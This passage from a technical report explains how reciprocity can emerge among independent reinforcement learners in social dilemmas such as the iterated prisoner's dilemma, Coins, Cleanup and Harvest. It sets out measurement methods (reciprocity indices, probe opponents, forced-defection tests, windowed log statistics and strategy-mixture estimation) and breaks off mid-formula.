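# Reciprocity in independent learners: how it emerges in social-dilemma reinforcement learning, and how it is measured

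## What are social dilemmas, independent learners and reciprocity?

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting (taking the selfish option), yet all of them do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In a shared fishery, for example, each boat profits from a bigger catch, but the stock collapses if every boat takes one. People often get out of such dilemmas through reciprocity, returning good for good and harm for harm, which makes defecting less rewarding.

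Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Since the 1990s, researchers have put such programs into social dilemmas in which each pursues its own reward. Some end up cooperating, but many do not. This report is about whether any of them come to reciprocate without a rule that requires it, which is harder to establish than whether they cooperate.

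### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. A player gets T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, which makes steady cooperation better for the pair than taking turns exploiting each other.

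*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares learning programs with human players, using T = 50, P = 25, S = 12 and several values of R. When R = 40, a player whose co-player cooperates earns 50 by defecting and 40 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the player earns 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Defecting earns more in both cases, so both players defect and get 25 each, although they would have got 40 each if both had cooperated.

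Repetition changes this, because a move can now affect what the co-player does later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later; a payoff two rounds later counts γ², and so on. Suppose the co-player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns R/(1 − γ) in total. Defecting now earns T once and P ever after, which comes to T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperation is the better choice when

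$$\gamma > \frac{T-R}{T-P},$$

a threshold that Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, also derive for learning players. With the payoffs above it is 0.4. Lower R to 32 and it rises to 0.72. Against a co-player whose future moves do not depend on the present one, defection stays best at any γ.

This calculation is an instance of the folk theorem. If players care enough about the future, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect. Cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is last. Both defect in that round because nothing follows it, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before and defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Experimenters often avoid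 this problem by ending the game at random. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, stopped each training game with probability 0.1 per round, which is equivalent to an endless game with γ = 0.9.

### Strategies that remember one round

In a memory-one strategy, a player's probability of cooperating depends only on the last round. That round has four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the co-player defected. Sixteen of these strategies are deterministic, meaning that each outcome always leads to the same move, and five of the sixteen come up often.

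| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Two copies, after one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | Cooperate again at once |
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D | Were defecting anyway |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | Take turns at defecting |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C | Both defect once, then cooperate |
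| Grim trigger (memory-one form) | C | C | D | D | D | Defect for good |

Tit-for-tat copies the co-player's last move. It became famous after winning a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, where Anatol Rapoport had entered it. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, many of them designed to counter it. Axelrod credited its success to four features, which *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) later used as design principles for learning agents. The strategy is nice (it starts by cooperating), clear (others can easily understand it and adapt to it), provocable (it retaliates against antisocial play) and forgiving (it cooperates again once the co-player does). Grim trigger is nice and provocable but not forgiving. Always-cooperate lacks only provocability,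 so co-players can exploit it.

These features describe tit-for-tat well, but they don't guarantee that a strategy will win. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* reports that a 2024 study of 45,600 tournaments by Glynatsi, Knight and Harper found that Axelrod's original advice does not generalise and that success depends heavily on who else is playing. A strategy that succeeds in a tournament is also not necessarily one where learning settles, and Usui and Ueda found that learning does not, in general, settle at tit-for-tat.

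### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learner repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it tries to learn a policy that earns the largest discounted sum of rewards.

Q-learning, the simplest method in common use, keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory that makes eight cells. The cell Q(s, a) holds the program's current estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. After each round the program revises one cell, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

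$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here r is the reward received, s′ the new state, and α the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose both players have just cooperated, γ is 0.9, α is 0.15 (the main setting of Kasberger and colleagues), and the program now defects while its co-player cooperates again. The reward is 50 and the new state is DC. Say the cell for defecting after CC held 300, and the better of the two cells for DC holds 280. The bracket comes to 50 + 0.9 × 280 = 302, and the cell moves from 300 to 300.3, so defection now looks slightly better. If the co-player retaliates, the values in the DC row will fall over later visits. The cell for defecting after CC will be pulled down only after those values fall, so a Q-learner learns slowly from punishment.

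The program also has to explore. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with some small probability it picks an action at random, so that it keeps learning about actions with low estimated values. Researchers usually reduce that probability towards zero during training.

A table doesn't work when the state is a picture of a game board, so policy-gradient methods replace it with a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each action. After some play, the algorithm estimates the advantage A of each action taken, which is how much better the result was than the network predicted. It then shifts the network's parameters θ in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A$, where π is the policy. This makes an action more probable if it went better than predicted and less probable if it went worse. Most neural-network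 experiments in this field use one of two policy-gradient algorithms, A3C or PPO.

### What makes a learner independent

Neither update rule has a term for another player. The co-player's move affects the update only through the reward and the next state, as any other part of the environment would. A learner is independent when it learns only from its own observations and its own reward, with no share in anyone else's reward and no model of how the others learn.

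An independent learner may still observe its co-player's last action, and it must do so to reciprocate. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that a policy that reciprocates past cooperation needs some memory of it. In a video game, the current frame often doesn't show who cooperated earlier, so an agent that acts on that frame alone cannot reciprocate, however long it trains.

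An independent learner treats other learners as part of its environment. The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, and a co-player that is itself learning breaks this assumption. The same action in the same state starts to produce different rewards and different next states, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls the moving target problem. For example, a Q-learner might find cooperation worthwhile while its co-player is returning it. If the co-player then drifts into constant defection, the value the Q-learner has stored for cooperating is out of date. The co-player may well have drifted in response to the Q-learner's own earlier changes.

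### Three grid games: Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing an action labelled "cooperate". In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation is a course of behaviour over many steps, and an agent must learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Three of these sequential games come up repeatedly.

**Coins** has two players on a 5 × 5 board, each with its own colour. Coins of both colours appear at random. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. An episode lasts 500 steps in Eccles and colleagues' version. If both players pick up every coin they can, about half of the coins each one takes are the other's colour. On average, each coin then earns the taker 1 point and takes 1 from the other player, so their combined score stays close to zero. Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfishly trained agents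 averaged 2 points each against one another, while agents they trained on the pair's joint reward averaged 68.

**Cleanup** is a public goods problem, usually for five players. Apples worth 1 point each grow in a field, at a rate that falls as waste builds up in a separate body of water. Past a certain level of waste no apples grow, and every episode starts just past that level. Someone has to clean up the waste, which earns no points, while the others stay in the field and eat apples.

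**Harvest** is a commons problem. Apples are again worth 1 point, and they regrow faster when other apples are nearby. In *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a recent suite of such games, a picked apple regrows with probability 0.025 per step if at least three other apples lie within a radius of two squares, 0.005 if two do, 0.001 if one does, and never if none do. A patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends, so players cooperate by leaving apples unpicked.

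Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define a social dilemma as a game in which mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, but defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (which they call fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. The prisoner's dilemma has both fear and greed. Hughes and colleagues let players in both Cleanup and Harvest fine one another with a beam. Guo and colleagues measured mainly greed in Cleanup, where a free-rider prospers once at least three others are cleaning, and mainly fear in Harvest, where a single defector can strip the patches the others were sparing.

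Selfish training does badly in all three environments. When Guo and colleagues gave each agent only its own reward, returns were 39 in Coins, 0 in Cleanup and 67 in open-field Harvest, compared with 164, 970 and 420 when all agents were trained on one common reward.

### Cooperation and reciprocity are different things

Those returns measure cooperation, meaning how much the agents help or refrain from harm. Agents reciprocate when their help depends on what the other agent did. Reciprocity can be direct, where an agent responds to what its co-player did to it, or indirect, where it responds to what its co-player did to others.

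Lerer and Peysakhovich's jointly trained Coins agents cooperated without reciprocity. They scored well with each other, but each kept sparing its partner's coins whatever the partner did. When paired with a selfish agent, each earned 58 points less than a selfish agent would have earned in its place. Reciprocity can also exist without cooperation. If two tit-for-tat players both defect in the same round, each copies the other's defection in every later round, so neither cooperates, although either would if the other had cooperated in the previous round.

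Two players can also be equally reciprocal but cooperate at different rates, so one can infer very little about reciprocity from a cooperation rate alone. *Direct Reciprocity* works through a match between two such players. The first cooperates with probability 0.9 after the co-player cooperates and 0.3 after the co-player defects. For the second, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. In both cases, cooperation by one player raises the probability that the other cooperates next by 0.6, but in the long run the first player cooperates in 9 rounds out of 16 and the second in 7.

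### Emergent and built-in reciprocity

Reciprocity is emergent when agents learn it because it increases their own reward in the original game, and built in when a designer programs it into the agents or adds a reward for it.

Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote reciprocity into their agent by hand. The agent first learns two policies, a cooperative one and a selfish one, by playing against copies of itself. A hand-written rule then chooses between them. The agent estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and when the running total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained. Eccles and colleagues instead encouraged reciprocity by giving agents an extra reward for matching how kindly another agent has been behaving.

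Baker's method lies in between. In each training episode the agents share random portions of their rewards and get only noisy information about who shares with whom, so each agent has to infer from the others' behaviour which of them share rewards with it. The reward has no term for reciprocity, and in the final tests each agent plays the original game only for its own reward. Baker calls the resulting behaviour emergent, which seems a fair description. But the designer changed the training games so that reacting to others would earn more reward, so the result does not show that self-interest alone would have produced reciprocity.

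### Why reciprocity is hard to start

The table shows a specific obstacle to reciprocity arising from self-interest alone. It gives the total discounted payoff of always-defect and of tit-for-tat against four co-players, with the payoffs used earlier (T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12) and γ = 0.9.

| Co-player | Always-defect earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 250 | 237 |
| Always-cooperate | 500 | 400 |
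| Coin toss every round | 375 | 312 |
| Tit-for-tat | 275 | 400 |

Reciprocating earns more reward than defecting only in the bottom row, where the co-player already reciprocates. An untrained program acts more or less at random, so two beginners face each other in the coin-toss row, and the first thing each can learn is to defect. Once both have learned it, they are in the top row, which is hard to leave. Tit-for-tat differs from always-defect only when the co-player has just cooperated, which a constant defector never does. If a co-player that has learned to defect cooperates in a random exploratory move, cooperating in return loses the learner 13 points and the co-player goes straight back to defecting, so a learner that adopts reciprocity early only loses reward.

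Baker makes the same point in terms of the variety of training partners. An agent trained against a mixture of constant defectors and tit-for-tat players would learn to match its opponent's behavior, but selfish learners that have all converged on defection never give one another that mixture. An experiment by Lerer and Peysakhovich supports the view that selfish learners fail to cooperate because of their partners, not their learning algorithm. They trained selfish learners in Coins against partners whose policies were fixed. The learners came to exploit an unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with a reciprocating agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich had designed.

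Cooperation is also hard to reach in evolutionary models. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which players copy whoever earns more. Populations usually ended up defecting unconditionally, but occasionally tit-for-tat spread enough for a more forgiving variant to take over. Some of the Q-learners that Kasberger and colleagues trained in pairs also learned to cooperate, but only when R and γ were high enough, and never in more than about 60% of rounds on average under their main settings.

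## How can a trained agent be tested for reciprocity?

If a trained agent that is no longer learning cooperates in every round with its training partner, this shows almost nothing about whether it reciprocates. Two copies of always-cooperate would do the same, and so would two copies of tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. All of these strategies cooperate after mutual cooperation (CC). They differ only in what they do after a round with a defection (CD, DC or DD), which never occurs if neither player makes a mistake. To tell them apart, a tester has to inspect the policy or create those situations.

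Agents can cooperate without reciprocating. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that earlier theoretical studies found cooperation among Q-learners that had no memory of past rounds and so could not reciprocate. Kasberger and colleagues found that some of their Q-learners learned to cooperate only if both players defected in the last round, a strategy they call win-shift, lose-shift. Two players who follow it alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so each cooperates half the time, but neither ever responds to cooperation with cooperation. Baker also trained some agents that cooperated with one another but often kept cooperating with a partner that defected in every round.

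### Reading the four probabilities

Apart from its first move, a memory-one policy consists of four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. With a neural network, the tester feeds in each of the four observations and notes the output. A simple reciprocity index compares the two states in which the co-player cooperated with the two in which it defected:

$$I = \frac{p_{CC}+p_{DC}}{2} - \frac{p_{CD}+p_{DD}}{2}$$

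An agent that cooperates with probability 0.9 after CC, 0.8 after DC, 0.3 after CD and 0.2 after DD scores 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6. Tit-for-tat has the highest possible score, 1. Grim trigger scores 0.5, because it cooperates after CC but not after DC. Always-cooperate and always-defect both score 0, as they should. Win-stay, lose-shift also scores 0, which is more surprising, since it plainly reacts to its co-player. Rearranging the index shows why:

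$$I = \frac{(p_{CC}-p_{CD}) + (p_{DC}-p_{DD})}{2}$$

The first bracket is the effect of the co-player's move when the agent itself has just cooperated, and the second is the effect when the agent has just defected. Both are 0 for always-defect, while for win-stay, lose-shift they are 1 and −1. After cooperating, win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection. After defecting, it keeps defecting if the co-player cooperated and switches to cooperation if the co-player defected. These two reactions are strong but opposite, so they cancel in the average.

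Reading a strategy this way soon becomes impractical as memory gets longer. An agent that remembers two rounds has 16 states, which allow 65,536 deterministic strategies. At that point, Kasberger and colleagues stopped classifying strategies by hand and estimated them from recorded play. Baker's agents have recurrent networks, which can carry information from every earlier round, and they also observe the time step. The same last round can therefore lead to different probabilities early and late in a match, so no fixed set of four probabilities describes the agent's strategy.

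### Labelling a Q-learner by its preferred actions

A Q-learner stores action values rather than probabilities, so researchers usually label its strategy by which action has the higher value in each state. Bertrand and colleagues define win-stay, lose-shift as having a higher Q-value for cooperating than for defecting after CC and DD, and a lower one after CD and DC.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, apply the method to a population of 20 Q-learners that can leave their partners. From the second round with a partner, an agent in the main experiment sees only that partner's last move. With two states and two actions, only four labels are possible: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of what the partner did. An agent counts as a tit-for-tat player if it values cooperation above defection after the partner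 cooperated, and defection above cooperation after the partner defected. The agents cannot be labelled win-stay, lose-shift because they do not see their own last move. The mix of strategies a study finds therefore depends partly on what its agents can observe.

A label also discards the size of the difference in value. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leave out the randomness in how agents choose, and in their set-up it can matter a lot. Their agents cooperate with probability

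$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau\,(Q_C-Q_D)}}$$

where $Q_C$ and $Q_D$ are the values of cooperating and defecting in the current state, and τ, which they set to 1, determines how strongly the agent favours the better action. Take two agents that both earn the label tit-for-tat. In the first, the preferred action leads by 3 points in each state, so it cooperates 95% of the time after cooperation and 5% of the time after defection, and its index is about 0.9. In the second, the preferred action leads by 0.1 points. It cooperates 52.5% of the time after cooperation and 47.5% after defection, for an index of 0.05, and a partner would hardly notice that it reciprocates. An agent that simply takes the higher-valued action once exploration has ended doesn't have this problem. But if it is still learning, a single update may reverse a narrow lead and change its label.

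A bigger worry is that some rows of the table may rest on very little experience. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) calculates that, at the lowest level of exploration considered, its Q-learners would visit each cell only about four times through random exploration alone. With a learning rate of 0.25, the cell's arbitrary initial value would still make up more than 30% of its value after those visits. The paper's main setting gives about 20 random visits, which reduces the initial value's share to a few percent. But exploration fades over time, so most of those visits happen early, when the co-player is also acting largely at random, and the learned values then describe responses to an untrained co-player rather than the trained one.

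Researchers usually stop training once the agents' preferred actions have stayed the same for a long time, such as the 100,000 periods used by Calvano and colleagues. This doesn't show that an agent has learned what to do in rarely visited states, because the entries for a state in its value table change only when it visits that state.

Even a correct table can mislead if one ignores where play has settled. Kasberger and colleagues found many Q-learners that had the same preferred actions as grim trigger but had not settled into mutual cooperation. Grim trigger cooperates only after CC, so these agents would always defect, and the researchers counted them as always-defect. The index still gives them 0.5. The researchers also counted agents that would defect only after DD as always-cooperate, if play had settled in some other state. They gave tit-for-tat the same label as suspicious tit-for-tat,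 which opens with defection, although two suspicious players never start cooperating.

### Playing the agent against fixed opponents

In a probe test, the tester plays the trained agent against opponents that follow fixed rules and compares its behaviour across them. The test needs no access to the policy. Baker used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and counted the agent's defections against an opponent that always defects and one that always cooperates. More defections against the defector relative to the cooperator are stronger evidence of reciprocity. To chart when reciprocity appeared during training, Baker also classed a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the defector than against the cooperator.

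This test is easy to work through by hand for strategies that remember one round. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and defects in the other nine. Win-stay, lose-shift also starts by cooperating, but it switches to defection after CD and back to cooperation after DD, so it alternates and defects five times. Neither strategy ever defects against always-cooperate. Both therefore comfortably meet Baker's criterion for reciprocity, although the index gives tit-for-tat 1 and win-stay, lose-shift 0.

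The table adds other strategies and shows what happens if the tester makes the agent defect in the first round. Each pair of numbers gives how often the agent defects in ten rounds, against always-defect first and always-cooperate second.

| Strategy | Index | Opening with cooperation | Opening with defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 9 and 0 | 10 and 1 |
| Grim trigger (memory-one form) | 0.5 | 9 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
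| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 5 and 0 | 5 and 10 |
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 9 and 9 | 10 and 10 |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | −0.5 | 5 and 9 | 5 and 10 |

The two measures give different results for win-stay, lose-shift because they cover different states. The index weights all four states equally, while in the probe test the agent's own moves help determine which states come up. If a win-stay, lose-shift player opens with cooperation against always-cooperate, it stays in CC for the whole match and never reaches DC, the state in which it would take advantage of a cooperator. With this opening, it clearly passes the test. If it opens with defection, it starts in DC and stays there, defecting ten times against the cooperator and only five times against the defector, so it clearly fails.

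The disagreement also depends on the match being short and free of errors. Suppose the agent occasionally makes the wrong move, equally often in every state. Against always-cooperate, one slip takes it from CC to DC, where it keeps defecting until another slip takes it back, so over a long match it spends about half its time in each state. It also defects about half the time against always-defect, so the difference between its two cooperation rates disappears, in line with the index. For an agent whose choice doesn't depend on its own last move, the two measures always agree in the long run, because the index is then the difference between its cooperation rates against the two opponents.

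Win-stay, lose-shift withdraws cooperation from a partner that breaks a run of mutual cooperation, but it also exploits a partner that tolerates being exploited. A single score can't express both, so the two measures can disagree about this policy without either being wrong. Where the policy is readable, it is better to report the two brackets of the index separately, because an agent with an index of 0 may still respond to its co-player. A probe test should start from a defecting opening as well as a cooperative one, because an agent that passes from a cooperative opening may not return cooperation after defection.

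Baker's yes-or-no criterion is also lenient. An agent that cooperated with a constant defector in nine rounds out of ten would pass if it never defected against a constant cooperator. An agent with a random policy can also pass by chance. If it tossed a coin every round, it would defect at least once more against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator in about 41% of pairs of matches, so a tester needs to average over many matches before applying the threshold.

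Probe opponents may also be unlike anything the agent met in training. Baker points out that if agents only ever see cooperation, there is no guarantee of how they will respond to defection. The same goes for selfish learners that have long since settled on mutual defection and then meet an unconditional cooperator. The agent's response may be an accident of how its network generalizes to unfamiliar input. The result still shows how the agent would treat such a partner, but it is weak evidence that training taught the agent either to reciprocate or not to.

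The probe test can be adapted to detect indirect reciprocity. Baker had three agents take turns playing in pairs while all of them watched. For the test, Baker replaced one of them with an agent that always defected or always cooperated. The tested agent sat out until the final round, when it met the replacement for the first time, so any difference in how it treated the two replacements could only come from what it had watched them do to someone else. In a second version, the tested agent first builds up a relationship with another trained agent. That partner then plays a constant defector, and finally the tested agent plays both. This version is harder because a partner that reciprocates will itself have defected on the defector, so an agent that judged others by their last move alone would treat the two alike.

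### Forcing a single defection

The forced-defection test disturbs an established relationship once and tracks what happens next, rather than pairing the agent with an extreme opponent such as always-defect or always-cooperate. Calvano and colleagues used it on Q-learners that set prices in a simulated market with two firms. Pricing is a social dilemma for the firms because they earn the most together if both charge high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other. The Q-learners learned to charge well above the competitive level. This alone did not show collusion, which to economists means that the threat of punishment keeps prices up, because the Q-learners might have failed to learn that undercutting pays.

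Each program chose among 15 prices and saw both firms' last prices, so there were 225 possible states. Once learning had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both programs then followed their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices then climbed back gradually, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total discounted profits of the program that made it, typically by 3% to 4%. The researchers never saw grim trigger. They suggest that it could not have lasted through training, because a random exploratory price cut would sooner or later have trapped both programs in a long punishment. They also traced where play led from each of the 225 states, and in 92% of 1,000 training runs it returned to the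 usual prices from every state.

Win-stay, lose-shift does very well on this test because two players following it soon recover from a single defection, unlike two tit-for-tat players. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) studied Q-learners in a market simple enough that their learned strategies could be read. The learners punished price deviations, and the most successful ones had learned win-stay, lose-shift.

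A forced defection can increase an agent's return even if its partner punishes it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (T = 50, R = 40, P = 25) and γ = 0.9, defecting once on a win-stay, lose-shift partner gains 10 points immediately and loses 15 in the next round, or 13.5 after discounting, so the partner's policy deters defection. If R is 32, the agent gains 18 and loses only 7 before discounting, so the same policy does not deter it.

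Several economists dispute that the price pattern shows reward and punishment. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars, even though a price rise helps the rival by leaving it with more customers. A program that responds the same way to help and to harm is reacting to a break in routine rather than reciprocating. The forced-defection test therefore needs a control in which the tester forces one agent to cooperate more than usual. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) also shows that strategies with no scheme of reward and punishment can generate the same price pattern after a forced cut.

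Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, ran the same kind of market with programs that observed only their own past prices, and they still learned to keep prices high. A program that departed from the high price then lowered its own profit by charging low prices for a while. Its rival could not respond because it could not observe the departure. A tester who checked only whether the deviation was profitable would wrongly conclude that the rival had enforced cooperation. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the most telling evidence is therefore the rival's first price after the forced cut. The rival's own previous price was the usual one, so only the other program's cut can have caused the change. In later periods both prices have moved, so it is hard to tell which of them the rival is responding to.

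Calvano and colleagues have some answers to these doubts. After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period, which one wouldn't expect if they were merely drifting back to their earlier prices. When the programs were retrained without any memory of past prices, profits fell to little more than the competitive level. Removing memory is also a useful test in its own right, because reciprocity cannot be what sustains any cooperation that remains.

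Courthoud proposes a more demanding test, freezing one agent and retraining the other against it. A fixed probe tests only one line of play, whereas retraining searches for any weakness in the partner's responses. Programs retrained against colluding rivals learned to exploit them with strategies more complicated than a single price cut, while those retrained against competitive rivals did not improve. The exploitation of colluding rivals is hard to reconcile with a calculation by Calvano and colleagues, who found that a program in their main setting could gain only about 0.2% on average by switching to the best possible response to its rival. If Courthoud's result holds more widely, an agent may punish a one-off defection well enough to deter it and still be open to exploitation by a partner that has time to learn.

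## How is reciprocity read from the record of training?

A test on a finished agent shows how it responds after training. The training log, which lists both agents' moves, can also show when that response appeared and whether it came before or after cooperation. But someone reading a log can't make a co-player defect, as a tester can. They have to work with the defections that happened and allow for everything else that was changing at the time.

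### Counting moves, window by window

The simplest measure compares how often an agent cooperates just after its co-player cooperated with how often it does so just after its co-player defected:

$$\Delta = P(\text{C} \mid \text{co-player's last move was C}) - P(\text{C} \mid \text{co-player's last move was D})$$

Δ is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an agent that ignores its co-player. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi et al., 2026), a set of 24 games for testing language models, computes simpler statistics for each episode, such as rates of cooperation and retaliation. For a learning agent, a researcher can divide training into windows, compute Δ in each and plot the results as a curve.

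The windows are essential because pooling all of training can make two agents look reciprocal when neither responds to the other. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and both cooperate with probability 0.9 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second. With 1,000 rounds in each half, the expected counts of one agent's cooperation are as follows.

| Part of training | After the co-player cooperated | After the co-player defected | Δ |
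|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 810 of 900 rounds (90%) | 90 of 100 rounds (90%) | 0 |
| Second half | 10 of 100 rounds (10%) | 90 of 900 rounds (10%) | 0 |
| Both halves pooled | 820 of 1,000 rounds (82%) | 180 of 1,000 rounds (18%) | 0.64 |

The agent looks like a fairly strict reciprocator in the pooled row because that row combines both halves of training. Most of the rounds that follow cooperation by the co-player come from the first half, when the agent cooperated whatever its co-player did. The co-player's last move therefore only indicates which half of training a round probably came from.

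The size of the illusion follows from a short formula. If two agents ignore each other and their probabilities of cooperating, p and q, change slowly over training, the pooled difference for the first agent is

$$\Delta_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)}{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)},$$

where the covariance and the mean $\bar q$ run over all of training. In the example this is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. If the co-player had instead risen from 0.1 to 0.9 while the agent fell, the result would be −0.64, and the agent would seem to do the opposite of whatever its co-player did. A lagged correlation (the correlation between one agent's moves and the other's moves one round earlier) has the same flaw, and in this example it also comes to 0.64.

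Matching learning curves are not enough to show reciprocity. Eccles and colleagues plot their agents' coin collection in Coins over training, and the imitator's curve closely follows the innovator's. Reciprocity would produce that match, but so would anything else that made both agents change together.

Narrower windows reduce the illusion of reciprocity but hold less data. If both agents' cooperation rates fall in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1, pooling the whole run produces an illusory Δ of about 0.21. Splitting the run into ten equal windows brings this below 0.005 in each, because the illusion shrinks with the square of the drift inside a window. But if the co-player defected only five times in a window, the agent's cooperation rate after defection can only be a multiple of 20%, and one chance move shifts Δ by 0.2.

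When agents update their policies only between episodes, a researcher can avoid this trade-off by computing Δ within each episode and then averaging over many episodes. This keeps an agent's response within an episode separate from its drift across training.

Even a single episode can contain a trend, however. Suppose two agents have learned to cooperate in the first eight rounds of a ten-round game and defect in the last two, whatever the other does. Each agent cooperates in seven of the eight rounds that follow the co-player's cooperation and defects in the one round that follows the co-player's defection, so Δ is 0.875 even though both agents respond only to the round number. Agents that can see the time step, as Baker's could, may well learn this behavior. Comparing the same round across many episodes from the same stage of training removes the problem.

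### Allowing for the agent's own last move

An agent can also look reciprocal because its partner reciprocates. Suppose an agent ignores its partner and repeats its own last move with probability 0.9. Its partner plays tit-for-tat, so the partner's last move copies the agent's move from two rounds ago. The agent's current move matches that one with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The agent therefore cooperates 82% of the time after the partner cooperated and 18% after the partner defected, and Δ is again 0.64. Narrower windows would not help here, because nothing has drifted.

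Splitting the rounds by the agent's own last move as well does help. The agent cooperates 90% of the time after cooperating and 10% of the time after defecting, whatever the partner did, so the effect of the partner's move is 0 in both groups. This split amounts to estimating the four memory-one probabilities from the log.

The same split matters in games where agents can cooperate to different degrees. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) simulates groups of four agents that follow a fixed model of human conditional cooperation, and plots each agent's contribution against what the other three gave in the previous round. An agent tends to contribute a lot after the others have. But an agent that contributed less than 0.4 in the previous round generally contributes little again, whatever the others gave. A single line fitted to all the points would therefore mix the agent's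 response to others with its tendency to keep giving little.

In grid games the researcher must also choose the lag between one agent's action and the other's response. In Cleanup, an agent has to walk to the waste before it can respond to another's cleaning by cleaning too, so a measure with a one-step lag will miss the response. A long lag includes it, but leaves more time for other causes, such as a change in the number of apples, to affect both agents.

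### Steady cooperation leaves nothing to count

If both agents cooperate in every round, the second term of Δ is zero divided by zero, however long the log is. Likewise, if both defect in every round, the log contains no evidence of how either agent would respond to cooperation.

A little randomness in play may still leave some of an agent's responses unobserved. Suppose two agents always cooperate, except that each defects by accident in 1% of rounds. In 4,000 rounds the co-player defects about 40 times, which is enough to estimate roughly how the agent responds to a defection when it has just cooperated. But both agents defect together in only 0.4 rounds on average, so the log will probably contain no example of what the agent does after mutual defection, the only state in which grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ.

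Exploration provides some very good evidence about reciprocity. When a Q-learner explores, a random number decides its move, so nothing that influences the co-player can also have caused that move. If the log marks exploratory moves, a researcher can compare the co-player's next move after exploratory defection and after exploratory cooperation, within a narrow window of training, and treat the difference as a response. Each exploratory defection is in effect a small forced-defection test. However, most exploration happens early in training, before there is a settled policy to study.

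Researchers can also fill the gap by choosing an agent's partners. *SODE* (2026), a study of language-model agents, subtracts an agent's cooperation rate with extortionate partners, which exploit it, from its rate with generous ones. The extortionate partners ensure that the record contains defections, so the method is closer to a probe test than to reading a log of ordinary training.

### Estimating a mixture of strategies

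Economists who study human players must infer their strategies from their moves. In 2011 Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the strategy frequency estimation method, which estimates what share of a population plays each strategy on a list.

The researcher starts by listing candidate strategies. For each player and each candidate, the researcher works out which move the candidate would have made in every round, given the history up to then, and counts the rounds in which the player did make that move (m) and those in which it did not (n). The method assumes that a player follows its strategy with probability σ in each round and otherwise makes a mistake. A player using strategy l would then produce the observed moves with probability $\sigma^{m}(1-\sigma)^{n}$. Writing $\phi_l$ for the share of players who use strategy l, the researcher looks for the shares and the σ that maximise

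$$\sum_i \ln \sum_l \phi_l\, \sigma^{m_{il}}(1-\sigma)^{n_{il}},$$

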